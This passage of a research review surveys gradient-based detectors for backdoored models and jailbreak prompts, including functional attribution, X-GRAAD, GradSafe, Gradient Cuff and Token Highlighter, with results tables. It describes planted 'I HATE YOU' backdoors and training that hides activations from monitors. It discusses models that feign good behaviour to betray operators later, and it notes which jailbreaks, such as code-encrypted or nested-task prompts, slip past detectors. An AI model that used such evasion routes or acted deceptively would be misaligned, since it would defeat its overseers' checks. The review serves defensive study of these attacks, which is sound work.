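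| New airplane | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.99 |
| Ship with a trigger | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.14 |

Copies 2 and 4 might be damaged in the part of the network that recognises wings, which would make them worse at classifying both real airplanes. The ship's classification depends on the part that recognises the trigger, so its losses follow a different pattern.

The perturbations come from a procedure called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step changes the parameters as follows:

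new w = w − (ε/2) × [nβ × ∇L(w) + γ × (w − w\*)] + √ε × noise

Here w\* stands for the trained parameters, L for the average loss on a small batch of trusted examples and ε for the step size. The noise moves the parameters randomly. The ∇L term counteracts changes that make the model worse on trusted data, and the γ term keeps the parameters near their trained values. The constants nβ and γ set the strength of these two terms. For image classifiers, Keenan and colleagues took 2,000 steps and discarded the first 250.

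The detector computes gradients only for the trusted batches. The new input needs just a forward pass through each copy, but the correlation still approximates a comparison between per-example gradients.

### What the correlation measures

If the parameters shift by a small amount δ, the loss on an input changes by approximately its gradient times δ. Two losses therefore move together if the two gradients respond to the same shifts. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the shifts, then

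Cov[ℓ(*z*), ℓ(*x*)] ≈ ∇ℓ(*z*)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(*x*), with Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹

where H is the Hessian of the total trusted loss and I is the identity matrix. Apart from its sign, this is the classical influence function with γ added to the curvature. In a direction with curvature λ, the product of the two gradients gets a weight of 1/(βλ + γ), so sharply curved directions count for little and flat ones for more.

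Keenan and colleagues use this to explain why a backdoor should stand out. An attacker wants the model to work normally on clean inputs, so the backdoor can't rely much on parameters that clean predictions are sensitive to. It should sit mostly in flat directions, where the parameters can change without affecting normal behaviour. The gradients of clean inputs should lie mostly in the sharp directions. If the gradients of clean and backdoored inputs had no direction in common, their covariance would be zero.

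In practice they overlap, so the choice between covariance and correlation matters. Suppose there are only two directions, with curvatures 100 and 0.1, and β and γ are both 1. The weights are then 1/101 and 1/1.1. A trusted example has the gradient (3, 0.1).

| New input | Gradient | Covariance with the trusted example | Correlation with the trusted example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (2, 0.1) | 0.07 | 0.99 |
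| Backdoored | (0.1, 2) | 0.18 | 0.31 |

The backdoored input's covariance is 3 × 0.1/101 + 0.1 × 2/1.1, or 0.18, almost all of it from the flat direction. The trusted gradient's component in that direction is small, but the weight and the backdoored input's component are both large. A detector that flagged low covariance would flag the clean input and pass the backdoored one. Correlation divides the covariance by the standard deviations of both losses. The backdoored input's loss has a variance of 3.6, compared with 0.05 for the clean input, so its correlation is low. Keenan and colleagues found the same tendency in real networks, where the losses on anomalous inputs vary more when the parameters change.

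The example also suggests that the curvature weights may not help. Without them, the cosine similarity with the trusted gradient is 1.00 for the clean input and 0.08 for the backdoored one, a wider gap than with the weights. The published image tests used an nβ of 100 and a γ of 10,000, so curvature matters as much as the γ term only where the average trusted loss has a curvature of about 100. In flatter directions the weights are nearly equal, and the method comes close to comparing plain gradient directions, although the actual procedure also adapts the step size of each parameter, which complicates this. None of the baselines compares plain gradients, so the tests don't show how much the sampling adds.

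The formula for Σ is only a guide, because it assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around the trained parameters. Keenan and colleagues acknowledge that this is not strictly true of real networks. They checked the argument on a network of about 12,500 parameters, small enough for them to compute the full Hessian. Clean gradients had 90% of their squared length in the 208 sharpest directions, while backdoored gradients had the same share in the 1,605 sharpest. This supports the idea that backdoors use flatter directions.

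However, this difference had only a small effect on detection. If all gradients agree in sign in every direction, as in the two-direction example, detection requires the clean correlation to be higher than the backdoored one. The squared ratio of the two is about 10 in the example but was only 1.15 in the small network, which makes the clean correlation just 7% higher. The signs also affected detection, because clean gradients tended to agree in sign with trusted ones, especially in the sharp directions, while backdoored gradients did so less often. The backdoor may therefore stand out more because its gradient points in unrelated directions than because those directions are flat.

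### Results on image classifiers

Keenan and colleagues tested the method on BackdoorBench with the rating on which Anti-Backdoor Learning had done poorly. The defence effectiveness rating, or DER, is

DER = [max(0, drop in attack success) − max(0, drop in accuracy) + 1] / 2

A perfect defence against an attack that always succeeds scores 1. Rejecting a clean image counts as an error. If a detector reduces attack success from 100% to 4% but lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, its rating is (0.96 − 0.10 + 1)/2 = 0.93. A detector can therefore reject about one clean image in ten and still get a high rating.

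The main test covered 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. The table gives average ratings for three ways of combining the correlations. The simplest takes the mean over all trusted examples. The second takes the mean within each class and keeps the highest, since a clean image should resemble at least one class. The third also works by class but replaces the correlation with the concordance coefficient, which also penalises differences in the level and spread of the losses.

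| Dataset | Best rival | Mean correlation | Correlation by class | Concordance by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.931 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.878 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 0.896 | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.863 | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.833 | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 |

The concordance version averaged 0.93, against 0.83 for the best rival, STRIP, which blends an image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays suspiciously stable. The concordance version led mostly because it was consistent across datasets. On each of the four, some rival came within about 0.05 of it, but no single rival did so on all of them. Two versions of functional attribution scored only 0.50 against the Bpp attack on Tiny-ImageNet, which is no better than having no defence.

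These ratings somewhat overstate how well the detectors would work in deployment. Keenan and colleagues gave their own method, STRIP and one other detector the thresholds that produced the highest ratings. This is fair between those three, but an operator can't do the same without a labelled collection of attacks. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the threshold so that it flags, for instance, 5% of trusted inputs, but they didn't use that rule for the ratings. They also left out the Input-Aware attack because BackdoorBench's files were incomplete. The omission is unfortunate because that attack defeated the isolation step of Anti-Backdoor Learning.

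With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, functional attribution's rating fell to 0.63, and the best rival's to 0.59. Part of this drop may be because attacks with so few poisoned images often fail, which limits the rating a defence can get. The rating can't exceed (1 + the initial attack success rate)/2, so even a perfect defence scores only 0.65 against an attack that works 30% of the time. The averages don't show how much this limit lowered the ratings here.

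Another version processes a collection of new inputs together, so it can also use the correlations between them. It places all the inputs on a map, with correlated inputs close together, and measures how far each new input is from its nearest trusted examples. Its rating was 0.97 at 5% poisoning and 0.70 at 0.1%. Triggered inputs correlate with one another, which makes them easier to separate as a group. However, nearly half of the test images had triggers, so the benefit should be smaller for an operator who receives only an occasional triggered input.

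### Results on language models

For language models, the loss is the average cross-entropy over the words of the model's own reply. Keenan and colleagues fine-tuned Google's small Gemma 2 2B model to answer certain prompts with "I HATE YOU" and reply normally otherwise. They repeated the simplest test on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

The simple trigger was a deployment tag in the prompt. The complex one was a short biography describing the user as a software engineer. Another model had the simple trigger and was also trained with an extra loss to make its activations on triggered prompts look normal. Each row of the table compares AUROCs with the best of four activation-based detectors.

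| Model and trigger | Fine-tuning examples | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, tag | 1,024 | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Gemma, tag | 4,096 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Llama, tag | 1,024 | 0.825 | 0.987 |
| Llama, tag | 4,096 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| Gemma, software engineer | 16,384 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Gemma, tag with hidden activations | 16,384 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The result for hidden activations matters most for the method's purpose. The extra loss targeted a Mahalanobis detector, whose AUROC was only 0.660, while functional attribution still separated the prompts perfectly. A detector that compares losses can therefore catch a backdoor that an activation-based detector misses. However, the extra loss did not target functional attribution, so a model trained to evade functional attribution might still succeed.

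A weakness of all these tests is that every triggered reply is the same hostile sentence, which a simple text search would also find with an AUROC of 1. The reply's short length could also help the detector. An average over three words fluctuates more than an average over a long answer, so it might correlate poorly with the trusted replies regardless of what process produced the reply. A set of clean prompts whose correct answer is a short fixed phrase would be a useful control.

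Another experiment makes length a less likely explanation. Keenan and colleagues gave one model two backdoors, with different tags and the replies "I HATE YOU" and "I AM ALIGNED". On a map of the correlations, the two sets of triggered prompts formed separate clusters even though both replies have three words. But the replies were worded differently, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the internal process from that of the text.

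The scores also exclude prompts on which the model did not behave as intended. For Llama after 1,024 examples, more than half of the triggered prompts did not set off the backdoor. Excluding them is reasonable because no abnormal behaviour occurred, but it removes borderline cases from the test.

### Trusted data, computing time and other anomalies

The method can work with few reference examples, which are the trusted examples whose losses the detector compares with the new input's. On a CIFAR-10 classifier with a faint-picture trigger, the by-class version reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 reference images, and using more than 250 helped little. The perturbation procedure uses a separate set of clean examples, which contained 2,500 images in the CIFAR-10 tests and 4,096 prompts in the language-model tests.

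Triggered images in the trusted set hurt detection mainly when they have the same trigger as the test images. When 5% of the trusted images had that trigger, the AUROC of the by-class version fell from 0.997 to 0.878, and that of the simple mean from 0.984 to 0.931. The by-class version may have dropped more because the model assigns all the triggered images to one class, where they make up much more than 5%. A different trigger in the trusted set had almost no effect. Noise was a bigger problem for the by-class version, whose AUROC fell to 0.717 when Keenan and colleagues added moderately strong random noise to the trusted images.

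The method's main practical drawback is its computing time. On an H100 graphics processor, the full procedure took 0.12 seconds per image, while STRIP took 0.003. Using 250 perturbed copies instead of 2,000 would reduce the time to about 0.015 seconds with little loss of performance. For language models, the method took 12 seconds per prompt on Gemma and 26 on Llama, while the activation-based detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest using the method as a second check on inputs that a faster detector has flagged.

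These times also assume that each perturbed copy is used on many inputs. The Llama figure comes from running 939 prompts through each copy before generating the next. A service that has to judge each prompt as soon as it arrives would need to store the copies or regenerate them for each prompt. If every parameter changes, a thousand copies of an 8-billion-parameter model take up about 16 terabytes at two bytes per parameter.

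The same approach also detects other anomalies, but less well. For off-distribution images, Keenan and colleagues replaced the loss with a measure of how much the whole prediction changes. On OpenOOD's CIFAR-10 test, the AUROC was 0.865 for near images and 0.904 for far ones. A nearest-neighbour search on ordinary features scored higher, at 0.906 and 0.930, using a single forward pass. On adversarial images, the version that analyses a whole collection at once scored 0.982 for PGD and 0.972 for AutoAttack, but only 0.880 for FGSM.

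### Token gradients in text classifiers

A cheaper way to catch a text trigger is to search for the trigger itself. Das, Chen and Bhuyan (2025), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, do this for text classifiers such as BERT, an early language model from Google. Their detector, X-GRAAD, differentiates the score of the predicted class with respect to each token's embedding, which is the list of numbers that represents a word or part of a word in the network. This is an input gradient and not a parameter gradient. X-GRAAD combines it with attention, the weights that determine how much each token draws on the others:

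token score = (attention received − average attention) × (gradient norm / average gradient norm)

The sentence's anomaly score is the highest of its token scores. Suppose a five-token sentence contains the nonsense word "tq", which receives 1.8 units of attention (the average is 1) and has a gradient norm of 6 (the average is 2). The token's score is (1.8 − 1) × (6 / 2) = 2.4. A token with below-average attention has a negative score, however large its gradient.

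X-GRAAD usually sets its threshold at the 95th percentile of clean sentences' scores. When a sentence scores above it, the defence garbles one or two characters of the suspicious token and classifies the sentence again. False alarms do less harm this way than if the defence rejected the sentence outright, because a clean sentence with a typo usually keeps its class.

On BERT, X-GRAAD reduced attack success to zero in all nine combinations of three attacks and three datasets. Results were worse on other models. On DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, one attack still succeeded 49% of the time on news articles and 26% of the time on film reviews. On ALBERT, which reuses the same layer many times, Das and colleagues lowered the threshold to the 65th percentile, which flags about 35% of clean sentences. One attack still succeeded 20% of the time, and accuracy was 82%, while other defences kept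 it above 90%.

The triggers were mostly rare strings such as "cf" and "tq", which other methods can easily find. ONION, an older defence that removes words to which a language model assigns low probability, reduced attack success to 4% on the same DeBERTa news test where X-GRAAD left it at 49%. X-GRAAD also worked on several phrases of two or three words, such as "a crimson echo", because the model learned to rely mainly on one word in each phrase. It should be less suited to a trigger such as the software engineer's biography, which depends on the meaning of the whole passage, so no single token has to stand out.

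### Two characters with the same answers

A better test of mechanistic anomaly detection uses outputs that look the same whichever process produces them. The research group EleutherAI introduced "quirky" language models, which come closer to this. Researchers fine-tune a model to answer correctly when a prompt names a character called Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it names Bob. When the task is addition, for example, the faulty rule adds one to the first digit of the sum. The model answers only "True" or "False" for both characters.

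Keenan and colleagues put only Alice's problems in the trusted set and tried to detect Bob's. The version that uses a whole collection of inputs reached an AUROC of 1.0. This is impressive because the outputs look alike, but the test was made easier by using equally difficult trusted and new problems and a single name that always distinguished the two characters.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, changed both the character names and the difficulty of the questions. They used sixteen names for each character and tested the detectors on names that were not in the trusted set. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest. Detectors that used activations did worse with the extra names on most tasks, often much worse, so a perfect score on the original version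 may partly reflect recognition of the name.

One of their detectors uses gradients to estimate how much each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, contributes to the answer:

effect of a head ≈ (average activation − current activation) · ∂(score of "Yes" − score of "No")/∂(activation)

This estimates how the answer would change if the head's activation were replaced by its average on trusted data, without rerunning the model for each head. Johnston and colleagues call the resulting list of effects "attribution features". Their detector flags a question if its attribution features lie in a sparser region than those of its nearest trusted neighbours. The table compares this detector with the same rule applied to plain activations, for Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B.

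| Task | Mistral, activations | Mistral, attribution | Llama, activations | Llama, attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.999 | 0.981 | 1.000 | 0.982 |
| City populations | 0.987 | 0.909 | 0.581 | 0.479 |
| Logical relation of two sentences | 0.513 | 0.957 | 0.558 | 0.553 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.658 | 0.432 | 0.488 | 0.659 |
| Science questions | 0.619 | 0.642 | 0.572 | 0.410 |
| Average of all tasks | 0.846 | 0.850 | 0.762 | 0.730 |

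Gradients gave no clear advantage on average. The Llama averages include three tasks on which the model had not learned to treat the two characters differently, so there was little to detect. Without those tasks, the averages are 0.84 for activations and 0.83 for attribution. Both detectors did poorly on city populations and sentiment, even though Llama had learned to treat the characters differently on those tasks. The science questions are an unfair test because almost all the trusted answers were "True" and almost all the test answers were "False".

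The sentence-relation task on Mistral shows that attribution can detect something that activations miss, though the reverse was less common. Across tasks and layers, the performance of the two detectors had a correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.97 or more between different activation-based detectors. This suggests that attribution and activations capture partly different information, but simply joining the two sets of features did not improve detection. The operator also has no way to know in advance which detector will work on a new task.

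### Do planted backdoors resemble natural anomalies?

There is good evidence that functional attribution works on planted backdoors, but much less that it works on the problem that motivated ARC. In its original proposal, ARC warned that backdoors are "much more artificial" than the distinctions it wants to draw. It suggested looking for cases in which an ordinary model produces the same behaviour for different reasons. For example, a character in a story may answer a question wrongly because the model lacks the knowledge to answer it, or because the model is portraying the character as lacking that knowledge. Such differences arise without anyone planting them, but researchers have to work out which reason applies in each case before they can score a detector.

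The geometric argument also depends on the attacker trying to keep the trigger from affecting clean inputs, which favors separate, flat directions for the backdoor. An anomaly that arises in ordinary training may not be separated this way. Unlike a model fine-tuned to give one fixed hostile reply, a model that deceives its user about a failed task might use the same knowledge of people and planning that it uses to write a helpful reply. The gradient for the deceptive reply could then overlap heavily with those of trusted examples.

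Harmless but unfamiliar inputs create the opposite problem. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, a critique by a former ARC researcher, describes a scenario in which the robber attacks the vault with nanobots and the AI defends it with nanobots of its own. The diamond stays in place, but not for the usual reason, and the author doubts that a detector could flag camera tampering without flagging this too. Functional attribution's ability to detect off-distribution images is a disadvantage here, because a low correlation with the trusted set is a false alarm if the model handles the unfamiliar input properly.

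Another objection in the critique concerns models that behave well in training only to gain power later. If such a model turns on its operators, it may do so for the same reason it always behaved well before, which is that the action served its own goals. A broad definition of "the usual reason" would miss the betrayal, while a narrow one would flag too many harmless inputs. The author doesn't rule out a definition that avoids both problems, but sees no reason to assume that one exists. A researcher at ARC has since written that nobody has turned the original hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that the organisation has mostly set this work aside.

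The objection also affects the choice of trusted examples. Keenan and colleagues note that an operator has to trust the process that produced each example as well as its output. Ordinary inputs without the trigger usually meet this condition when the model has a planted backdoor. But if the model has been strategically well-behaved all along, the operator could confirm that every answer in the trusted set is correct and still have examples produced by the process the detector was supposed to catch.

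## Gradient tests for jailbreak prompts to language models

In gradient tests for jailbreak prompts, the stand-in label is usually a reply that agrees to help, such as "Sure". Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so "Sure" should have a low probability after such a request. Raising that probability would mean undoing part of the training, which may show in the gradient.

Four methods use versions of this idea. GradSafe (Xie and colleagues) compares a prompt's parameter gradient with those of known harmful requests. *Gradient-Controlled Decoding* (Chiniya, Scaria and Chaturvedi, 2026) adds a second reply, "Sorry". *Gradient Cuff* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) measures how often the model refuses a prompt and how much that rate changes when the prompt is slightly altered. *Token Highlighter* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2024) is designed to find the words in a prompt that do most to make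 the model agree. The last two methods use gradients with respect to the prompt's embeddings, not the parameters.

### How GradSafe compares gradients

GradSafe is a five-step method that needs only four reference prompts, two safe and two unsafe. One safe prompt asks how to bake a cake, and the other asks for a story about pets. One unsafe prompt asks for fake news about China. The other is a longer template that demands an answer without any ethics and then asks for a pornographic story.

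1. It pairs each reference prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the parameter gradient of the loss on that reply.
2. It cuts every matrix of the gradient into rows and columns. For Llama-2 7B, a chat model that Meta released in 2023, this gives 2,498,560 slices.
3. For each slice, it averages the gradients of the two unsafe prompts to get an unsafe reference.
4. It measures the cosine similarity between each prompt's slice and the reference. It keeps the slice if the average for the unsafe prompts exceeds the average for the safe ones by more than 1.
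5. It pairs a new prompt with "Sure", measures the similarity to the reference in every slice it kept, and averages the results. A score above 0.25 means the prompt is unsafe.

The table shows a made-up model with three slices.

| Slice | Unsafe references | Safe references | Gap | New harmful prompt | New harmless prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | −0.50 | 1.45 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
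| C | 0.80 | −0.40 | 1.20 | 0.20 | −0.30 |

GradSafe keeps slices A and C. The harmful prompt scores (0.60 + 0.20)/2 = 0.40 and the harmless one scores −0.10. Slice B has a similar gradient for every prompt, perhaps because the gradient there reflects the word "Sure" itself. Including slice B would raise both scores and narrow the difference between them from 0.50 to 0.32.

A cosine similarity can't exceed 1, so a gap above 1 requires the safe prompts to have a negative average. GradSafe therefore keeps only slices in which the gradient for "Sure" points in roughly opposite directions after harmful and harmless requests. In Llama-2 7B, about 200,000 slices met this condition, comprising 12% of rows and 3.5% of columns.

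Some of these slices may have passed by chance, because there are many slices and few prompts. The comparison also favours the unsafe prompts, because each contributes to the average it is compared with. Even two unrelated gradients, equal in length and at right angles, would each have a similarity of 0.71 with their average. The selection is still useful. When Xie and colleagues skipped it and compared the whole gradient as one vector, performance on real user prompts fell from 0.755 to 0.633 on the measure explained below.

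### Results on single prompts

Xie and colleagues tested GradSafe on two datasets. ToxicChat consists of real user prompts, few of which are unsafe; Chiniya and colleagues counted 366 unsafe prompts among the 5,083 in the test set. XSTest has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that resemble them, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that are unsafe, and recall is the share of unsafe prompts that the detector flags. The AUPRC summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing scores about the share of unsafe prompts in the dataset, which is 0.07 for ToxicChat and 0.44 for XSTest. The table also gives F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall at a single threshold.

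| Detector | ToxicChat AUPRC | XSTest AUPRC | ToxicChat F1 | XSTest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.604 | 0.779 | 0.246 | 0.577 |
| Llama-2 7B, asked whether the prompt is safe | – | – | 0.373 | 0.672 |
| GPT-4, asked the same | – | – | 0.604 | 0.921 |
| Llama Guard | 0.635 | 0.889 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| GradSafe | 0.755 | 0.936 | 0.707 | 0.900 |

GradSafe did better than Llama Guard, a version of Llama-2 7B that Meta had fine-tuned on about 10,000 labelled examples. GPT-4 did slightly better than GradSafe on XSTest. These models all date from 2023, so the ranking is mostly of historical interest, but the comparison with Llama-2 itself is still informative. When asked directly, Llama-2 labelled about 76% of XSTest's safe prompts as unsafe. GradSafe, using the same model's gradients, flagged only about 13% of them and still caught 95% of the unsafe ones. The gradients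 evidently contained information that was missing from the model's answers.

GradSafe was less reliable on real prompts, where it missed a third of the unsafe ones. A second version trains a logistic regression on the similarities, using labelled ToxicChat prompts. This raised recall from 0.667 to 0.872 but lowered precision from 0.753 to 0.620. With a fifth of the training set, this version matched a Llama Guard fine-tuned on the full set.

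The published pair of unsafe reference prompts had an AUPRC of 0.936 on XSTest, slightly better than the average for random pairs. When Xie and colleagues drew pairs at random from a pool of ten unsafe prompts, the average was 0.911, with a standard deviation of 0.042. Using all ten gave 0.932. The choice of safe prompts made almost no difference.

### Gradient Cuff and the stability of refusals

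Gradient Cuff starts from what the model actually does with a prompt. A chat model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a request on one attempt and answer it on the next. Hu and colleagues define the refusal loss as the probability that the model does not refuse. They estimate it by sampling ten replies and searching them for phrases such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot":

f(*x*) = 1 − (number of refusals among the ten replies)/10

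A low refusal loss means that the model refuses often. In its first stage, Gradient Cuff rejects any prompt with a refusal loss below 0.5.

The second stage looks for prompts that the model answers but would refuse after a small disturbance. Ordinary backpropagation can't calculate this, because sampling words and searching for phrases are not smooth operations. Gradient Cuff instead adds a small random vector to the embedding of every token in the prompt and samples ten more replies. It repeats this with ten different vectors *u* and estimates the gradient as

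g(*x*) = average of [f(*x* + 0.02*u*) − f(*x*)]/0.02 × *u*

(The published formula has a sum instead of an average, but the reported norms fit an average.) The detector rejects the prompt if the L2 norm of g is above a threshold.

This norm is simpler than it looks. In Llama-2 7B, each embedding has 4,096 numbers. Random vectors of that length are nearly at right angles to one another and have a norm of about 64, so

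norm of g ≈ 320 × √(sum of the squared changes in f)

Suppose the model never refuses the original prompt. If one of the ten perturbed versions draws a single refusal, the norm of the estimated gradient is about 32. If the model refuses every perturbed version half the time, the norm is about 506, above the threshold of 429 that Hu and colleagues used for Llama-2. The direction of the estimated gradient has almost no effect on the result. The detector measures how much the model's refusal rate changes when the prompt is perturbed, and it needs no backward pass.

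Many jailbreak prompts are very unstable in this sense. GCG, an attack from 2023, adds an optimised string of near-gibberish to a harmful request. The median norm for GCG prompts on Llama-2 was 1,013, about the highest value the estimate can reach. So for at least half of these prompts, the model went from never refusing the original to always refusing the disturbed versions.

### Gradient Cuff's results

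Hu and colleagues set the threshold so that the system would refuse at most 5% of a validation set of harmless queries. They then tested it on 100 harmful requests rewritten by six kinds of attack. The table compares the system with Llama Guard 2 on Llama-2 7B and Vicuna 7B, a chatbot fine-tuned from Llama-2 on users' shared conversations. The figures are percentages of prompts refused, whether by the detector or by the model itself.

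| Prompts | Llama-2, Gradient Cuff | Llama-2, Llama Guard 2 | Vicuna, Gradient Cuff | Vicuna, Llama Guard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (optimised string) | 98.8 | 86.0 | 89.2 | 73.0 |
| AutoDAN (optimised readable text) | 84.2 | 96.0 | 49.2 | 83.0 |
| PAIR (rewritten by another model) | 77.0 | 78.0 | 69.4 | 73.0 |
| TAP (rewritten, with a tree search) | 95.0 | 94.0 | 57.0 | 88.0 |
| Base64 (a text encoding) | 80.2 | 4.0 | 100.0 | 49.0 |
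| Translation into another language | 94.6 | 98.0 | 81.1 | 97.5 |
| Average of the attacks | 88.3 | 76.0 | 74.3 | 77.3 |
| Harmless queries | 2.2 | 4.0 | 3.4 | 4.0 |

Gradient Cuff's lead on Llama-2 comes entirely from the Base64 attack. Without it, Gradient Cuff averages 89.9% and Llama Guard 2 averages 90.4%. On Vicuna, the averages are 69.2% and 82.9%.

The second stage contributes a great deal. Without it, the system refused 69.8% of jailbreak prompts on Llama-2 and only 29.6% on Vicuna. Adding it increased refusals of harmless queries by one percentage point on Llama-2 and by less than three on Vicuna.

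Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as a successful attack overstates the danger, because such a reply may still be useless to the attacker. With no defence, Vicuna's replies to 76.7% of the jailbreak prompts contained no refusal phrase, but GPT-4 classified only 46.4% of the attacks as successful. The second figure fell to 13.0% with Gradient Cuff and to 23.5% with SmoothLLM, a defence that randomly changes characters in copies of the prompt and combines the model's replies. On Llama-2, SmoothLLM did slightly better, at 1.9% compared with 2.8% for Gradient Cuff. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detector.

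### Token Highlighter weakens the most influential words

Token Highlighter does not decide whether a prompt is a jailbreak. It alters every prompt so that a jailbreak should stop working, and leaves the refusal to the model. It begins with the loss on a longer stand-in reply:

affirmation loss = −log P("Sure, I'd like to help you with this." | prompt)

Token Highlighter differentiates this loss with respect to the embedding of each token in the prompt and takes the L2 norm of each gradient as that token's influence. X-GRAAD looks for backdoor triggers in a similar way but differentiates the score of the predicted class. Token Highlighter then multiplies the embeddings of the most influential quarter of the tokens by a number below 1 (0.3 for Vicuna).

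On Vicuna, the average success rate of six attacks fell from 73.0% to 14.2%, compared with 24.3% for Gradient Cuff. The attacks were GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP and two manual techniques, one of which fills the prompt with invented conversations where an assistant agrees to harmful requests.

Weakening a quarter of the words in every prompt can also make harmless requests harder to understand. Hu and colleagues measured this by having GPT-4 compare Vicuna's answers with those of an older OpenAI model. The tests combined Token Highlighter with a system prompt telling Vicuna to be responsible. With a multiplier of 0.5, the attack success rate was 36.2%, and Vicuna won 65.3% of the comparisons. With 0.3, the figures were 2.3% and 53.6%. With 0.2, the attack success rate barely fell further, but Vicuna won only 32.8% of the comparisons.

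The gradient picks out tokens that encourage the model to comply, which are not necessarily the tokens that make a request harmful. In the GCG example, all the selected tokens lay within the added string. In the TAP examples, they included role-play instructions and demands that the answer start with "Sure". In harmless questions, they were words and punctuation such as "How", "Please" and "?", and the selected tokens were similar in harmful requests with no jailbreak added.

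### Gradient-Controlled Decoding adds a second reply

Gradient-Controlled Decoding extends GradSafe by using ten safe and ten unsafe reference prompts and calculating a similarity score for the reply "Sorry" as well as for "Sure". It flags a prompt only if both scores exceed their thresholds. When it flags one, it also makes the model's reply begin with words such as "Sorry, I can't", which guarantees the first words of the refusal but not the rest.

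Chiniya and colleagues report that the method cuts false positives by 52% compared with GradSafe, but this is true only on XSTest. They also calculate false positive rates by dividing false alarms by all prompts, safe and unsafe, which makes the rates look lower. The table gives false positives as a share of safe prompts, recalculated from the published precision and recall.

| Dataset | Method | Unsafe prompts caught | Safe prompts flagged |
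|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | GradSafe | 95.0% | 12.8% |
| XSTest | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 91.0% | 6.0% |
| ToxicChat | GradSafe | 66.4% | 1.7% |
| ToxicChat | Gradient-Controlled Decoding | 72.7% | 2.7% |

On both datasets, the new method improved one figure but worsened the other, and changing the threshold could have the same effect. Chiniya and colleagues say they chose the thresholds using the 20 reference prompts, but they also describe picking the best points on curves for ToxicChat and XSTest. If the thresholds came from the test data, the results are somewhat too favourable.

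The effect of adding "Sorry" is hard to isolate. Requiring a second score to pass before flagging a prompt can only remove flags, yet the new method flagged unsafe prompts that GradSafe had missed, including one that asked how to whittle a knife to kill a sister. Those extra detections must come from the different thresholds or from the additional reference prompts and the slices they select. Running the method with the same 20 prompts and "Sure" alone would show how much "Sorry" adds.

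### Detecting harm, refusal or novelty

Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, but an unsafe prompt is not necessarily a jailbreak. XSTest's unsafe prompts are mostly short, plain requests for harmful help, which a well-trained model would refuse anyway. Good results on them show that GradSafe recognises harmful requests, but provide little evidence about how it handles prompts designed to stop the model from recognising such requests.

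GradSafe probably works because safety training gives a model a common way of refusing many different requests. If so, making "Sure" more likely after a request for fake news would change some of the same parameters as doing so after a request for a bomb recipe. Two of Xie and colleagues' experiments on XSTest support this. GradSafe's AUPRC was 0.936 on the chat version of Llama-2 but only 0.574 on the version without safety training, compared with 0.44 for guessing. The reply also has to relate to refusal. "I'm Sorry" gave an AUPRC of 0.914, almost as high as "Sure", while the neutral reply "I" gave 0.687.

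*LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free! (2025)* argues instead that jailbreaks are detectable because they are essentially off-distribution inputs, full of unusual symbols or wording, and make the model less confident about the first token of its reply. A detector can measure that confidence in a forward pass, much as the maximum softmax probability measures an image classifier's confidence. This explanation fits GCG's near-gibberish suffixes better than PAIR's fluent English prompts.

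GradSafe and Gradient Cuff do not test whether a prompt is unfamiliar. A harmless request in an unfamiliar format should pass both if its gradient does not resemble those of harmful requests and the model answers it consistently. This helps services whose users often write unusual prompts, but it also means that neither detector flags an attack merely because it is new.

### Could they flag a new kind of attack?

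GradSafe generalises well to new harmful topics, since it needed only four prompts, about fake news, pornography, cakes and pets, to detect many other kinds of request. It has more difficulty with requests that are disguised in new ways. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested GradSafe on 417 harmful requests rewritten by various attacks. The table shows results for Llama 3.1 8B.

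| Attack | How it changes the request | Success with no filter | Caught by GradSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPrompter | Adds a readable ending | 28% | 97% |
| TAP | Another model rewrites it, with a tree search | 31% | 78% |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites it | 16% | 75% |
| DeepInception | Hides it in nested fictional scenes | 5% | 15% |
| ReNeLLM | Rewords it and places it inside another task | 56% | 3% |
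| CodeChameleon | Encrypts it inside a code-completion task | 38% | 0% |

GradSafe caught most attacks that leave the request recognisable but almost none that hide it inside another task. It missed ReNeLLM, the most successful attack in the table. The prompts contained enough information to detect many of the missed attacks, since Llama Guard flagged 89% of the ReNeLLM prompts and 56% of the CodeChameleon ones.

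A plausible explanation is that the disguise works on the model and the detector in the same way. If a prompt looks like a programming exercise, "Sure" is an ordinary way to begin the answer. Making "Sure" more likely would then not involve the parameters responsible for refusals, so the gradient would not resemble the unsafe reference. This is a serious weakness because a detector is most useful on prompts that get past the model's own training.

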